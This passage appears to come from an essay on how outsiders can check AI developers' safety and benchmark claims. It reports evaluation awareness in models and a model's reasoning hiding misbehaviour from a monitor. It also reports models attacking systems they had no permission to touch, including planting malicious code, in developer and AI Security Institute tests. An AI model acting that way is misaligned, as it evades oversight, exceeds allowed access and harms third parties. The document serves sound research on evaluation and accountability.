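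Models are quite good at spotting tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models a mix of test conversations and real ones and asked which were which. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 89 per cent of the time and the weakest about 76 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Within each of the three closed-model families, the newest model did best. Because the models were asked to make this judgement, the results don't show whether they would make it unprompted or act on it.

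Evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *Value Leakage* (2026) studied how models' own values bias their answers. When researchers added a note saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation, bias fell sharply in almost all the models shown. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work on open models in which adding remarks about being tested to a model's reasoning, or removing them, changed its answers very little. These results aren't necessarily in conflict, since a model may recognise a test without writing that down. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, also found that recognising a test and behaving differently in it don't always go together.

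A tester can at least report how often a model's output mentions that it may be in a test. Apollo Research did this for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports such mentions in 41 per cent of Apollo's samples at one reasoning setting and 51 per cent at a higher one. Apollo had only three days for the work, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw weren't substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the rate of such mentions in the developer's safety tests with the rate in real traffic. If the mentions are far more common in the tests, the tests probably look artificial.

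### Checking the people who check

To back-check an AI evaluation, as the engineers did for pollution readings in Gujarat, a second evaluator needs the same saved version of the model, the exact prompts, the settings and the rules for marking answers. The random sample can be small. If an auditor has made up five results out of 100 and a second evaluator repeats 20 at random, the chance that those 20 include at least one made-up result is about 68 per cent. That might be enough to deter an auditor who could lose a licence.

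The closest thing to an independent check on AI developers' own figures comes from Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks itself. Epoch compared published scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, with scores from its own runs, using the best model it had tested from each of eight companies. None of the eight pairs of scores differed significantly. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a published score of 85.7 per cent and scored 84.5 per cent in Epoch's runs. The largest gap was 2.8 percentage points, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

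Epoch's comparison of its own scores with eight published ones is good evidence against large exaggerations, at least on this test. It couldn't have caught small ones, because Epoch's scores were uncertain enough that only gaps of at least about four to six points counted as significant. Six of the eight published scores were higher than Epoch's, but mostly by less than two points. For one of the eight, Mistral's model, Epoch had to use a score from a third party that Mistral had endorsed.

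A mismatch between a developer's score and an independent one doesn't prove that anyone cheated. Anthropic reported 65 per cent on the same questions for a Claude model in October 2024, while Epoch AI got about 55 per cent over 16 runs. Epoch attributed the difference to settings, such as the wording of the prompt, which companies often don't publish. A larger project comparing developers' scores with independent ones, described on the web page *How We Built This*, found that the developers' scores were typically about 0.2 points higher, though only 15 benchmarks had enough data to compare.

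Like any repeat of the same test, these re-runs couldn't detect a model that had trained on the questions.

### Looking for results just past the line

When a limit matters, it helps to plot how many results fall just on either side of it. A cluster on the passing side was part of what exposed Gujarat's auditors. Someone could check New York's hiring audits the same way, using the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. Suppose 40 published ratios lie between 0.78 and 0.82. If nothing special happens at 0.8, about half should be on each side. If 30 were above it and only 10 below, and the ratios were independent, chance would produce a split at least that uneven in that direction only about once in 900 times.

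The method needs dozens of results measured against the same limit, so it won't work on most frontier thresholds. A single figure, such as the 1.97 in Anthropic's private report, can't show clustering even though it is close to 2.

A cluster can also have an innocent explanation. A system built to meet Meta's 10 per cent target for housing adverts might legitimately stop adjusting at 9.8, so a cluster needs to be confirmed with a second measurement, as in Gujarat. A company may also repeat a borderline test until it passes. A model with a 30 per cent chance of passing each time has an 83 per cent chance of passing at least once in five tries, even though every reported number is genuine. An audit cited in *NitiBench+* found that companies did something similar on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, by testing dozens of private versions and publishing the best. Asking for every run,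 including the failures, would reveal this kind of selection.

### Following one finding to the end

The most direct test is to trace what happened after a single finding. A researcher records the date and model version, finds out what the company changed and when, repeats the original test along with some variations, and then looks for a difference in real use. The Belfer Center team did the first part of this for 179 findings, using public responses. Doing the rest would require the company's own change records.

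OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack shows how far this can go, although it followed an incident, not an auditor's report. OpenAI says it tightened its controls on training and testing afterwards, and it built a new test based on what had gone wrong. The test gave models very difficult hacking problems and included a tempting shortcut on a nearby system they had no permission to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4 per cent of attempts, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI says it hadn't trained Astra on imitations of this test, though it had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in general.

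The developer's own test had found no fault, but the UK AI Security Institute found one when it wrote its own simulation of a similar situation, in which a model stuck on a hacking exercise seems to have been given internet access by mistake. When the instructions didn't specify whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by slipping malicious code into other people's software. With clearer instructions, it did so in 2 of 500. The institute's test and the developer's differ too much to compare their rates directly. Astra also often considered that the setting might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much that affected Astra's behaviour.

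The last link, from the re-test to real use, is missing here, as it usually is. This approach also favours fixes with one cause and a clear date, because they are easy to follow. A change in what managers worry about may matter more and leave nothing to trace.

### Counting what a document describes

Researchers can measure more than the length of company documents. Karasan (2026), in *The AI Disclosure Paradox*, collected 26,279 passages about AI from large American companies' financial filings from 2017 to 2025, and separated statements about AI already in use from the rest. A passage counted as in use only if it identified the company or one of its units, the technology and its purpose, and stated that the technology was running or already in place.

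| Passages per 100 filings | 2017–2022 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All passages about AI | 29.3 | 185.4 |
| Passages about AI in use | 7.6 | 24.9 |
| Share about AI in use | 25.8% | 13.5% |

Companies wrote over six times as much about AI but only about three times as much about using it. Most of the growth was in general or unclear statements. Karasan calls this dilution, because the number of concrete statements rose even as their share fell. It would have been displacement if general statements had replaced the concrete ones.

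A language model first sorted the passages and missed almost half of the statements about use, so Karasan corrected the totals using 1,000 passages that a person had labelled with some help from AI. The study doesn't check whether the companies were telling the truth, and several passages may describe the same system.

The same count would work on system cards. Suppose a report grows from 60 pages to 110, and the pages with results an outsider could check increase from 15 to 22. Readers have seven more pages to check, although the share of such pages has fallen from 25 to 20 per cent, which looks like padding. A critic who quoted only the share would be as misleading as a company that quoted only the length.

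### Records, staff and incidents

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that querying a model reveals nothing about its developers' intentions or whether they follow good practice. To assess those, an investigator needs evidence from inside the company.

A company's own records are usually the best evidence of what changed and when. The most convincing are those staff made for their own use, such as code changes, training settings and alarm logs, because nobody wrote them to impress an auditor. But the company chooses which records to keep and which to hand over. An auditor can ask for the records from a random week instead of accepting the company's examples.

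A company can also use its records to run tests that outsiders can't. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to earlier models and had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce the next step, using simulated tools. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Real tasks look less like tests than invented ones do, although Astra still mentioned being tested in 9.6 per cent of them, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. The monitor's reliance on what the models wrote in their reasoning is a bigger worry. OpenAI reports in the same system card that Astra reveals less about its misbehaviour in its reasoning than Sol does, so some of the apparent improvement may come from misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

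Staff can explain why something changed and describe things nobody recorded, such as a warning given in a corridor. They are less reliable on dates and numbers. Some will defend their own work, others may have a grudge, and people who fear for their jobs may say nothing. An investigator should interview several people separately and ask about events that would have left a record. "Who could have stopped the March launch, and did anyone try?" is more useful than "Is safety taken seriously here?" If three engineers describe the same argument and the calendar shows a meeting that day, their account is strong evidence.

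Incident data comes closest to measuring harm, but it's the easiest to misread. As with the American injury logs, a company that starts recording properly will seem to get worse. A raw count also ignores how much people use the system. If incidents rise from 20 to 30 while use grows from 10 million conversations to 30 million, the rate has halved, from two per million to one. For the rarest and worst dangers there may be no incidents, so an investigator has to rely on near misses, records and tests.

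### What each claim needs

The evidence below is the minimum that would support each claim. A company would need more to prove any of the later claims beyond doubt.

| Claim | Least evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| "We have a stronger policy" | The old and new texts, with every change marked |
| "We now test differently" | Dated records of tests under the new procedure, from a sample that an outsider picked |
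| "Our published score is accurate" | An independent re-run on the same model version with the same settings |
| "We fixed the fault" | A dated change to the system, and an outside re-test with unseen questions |
| "The fix works in ordinary use" | Repeated measurement without warning, or a replay of real tasks, with a check on whether the model noticed |
| "The audit caused the improvement" | A comparison with similar unaudited organisations, or dated records that link the decision to the audit |
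| "Fewer people are being harmed" | Incidents per use, recorded in the same way before and after, and a check on other explanations |
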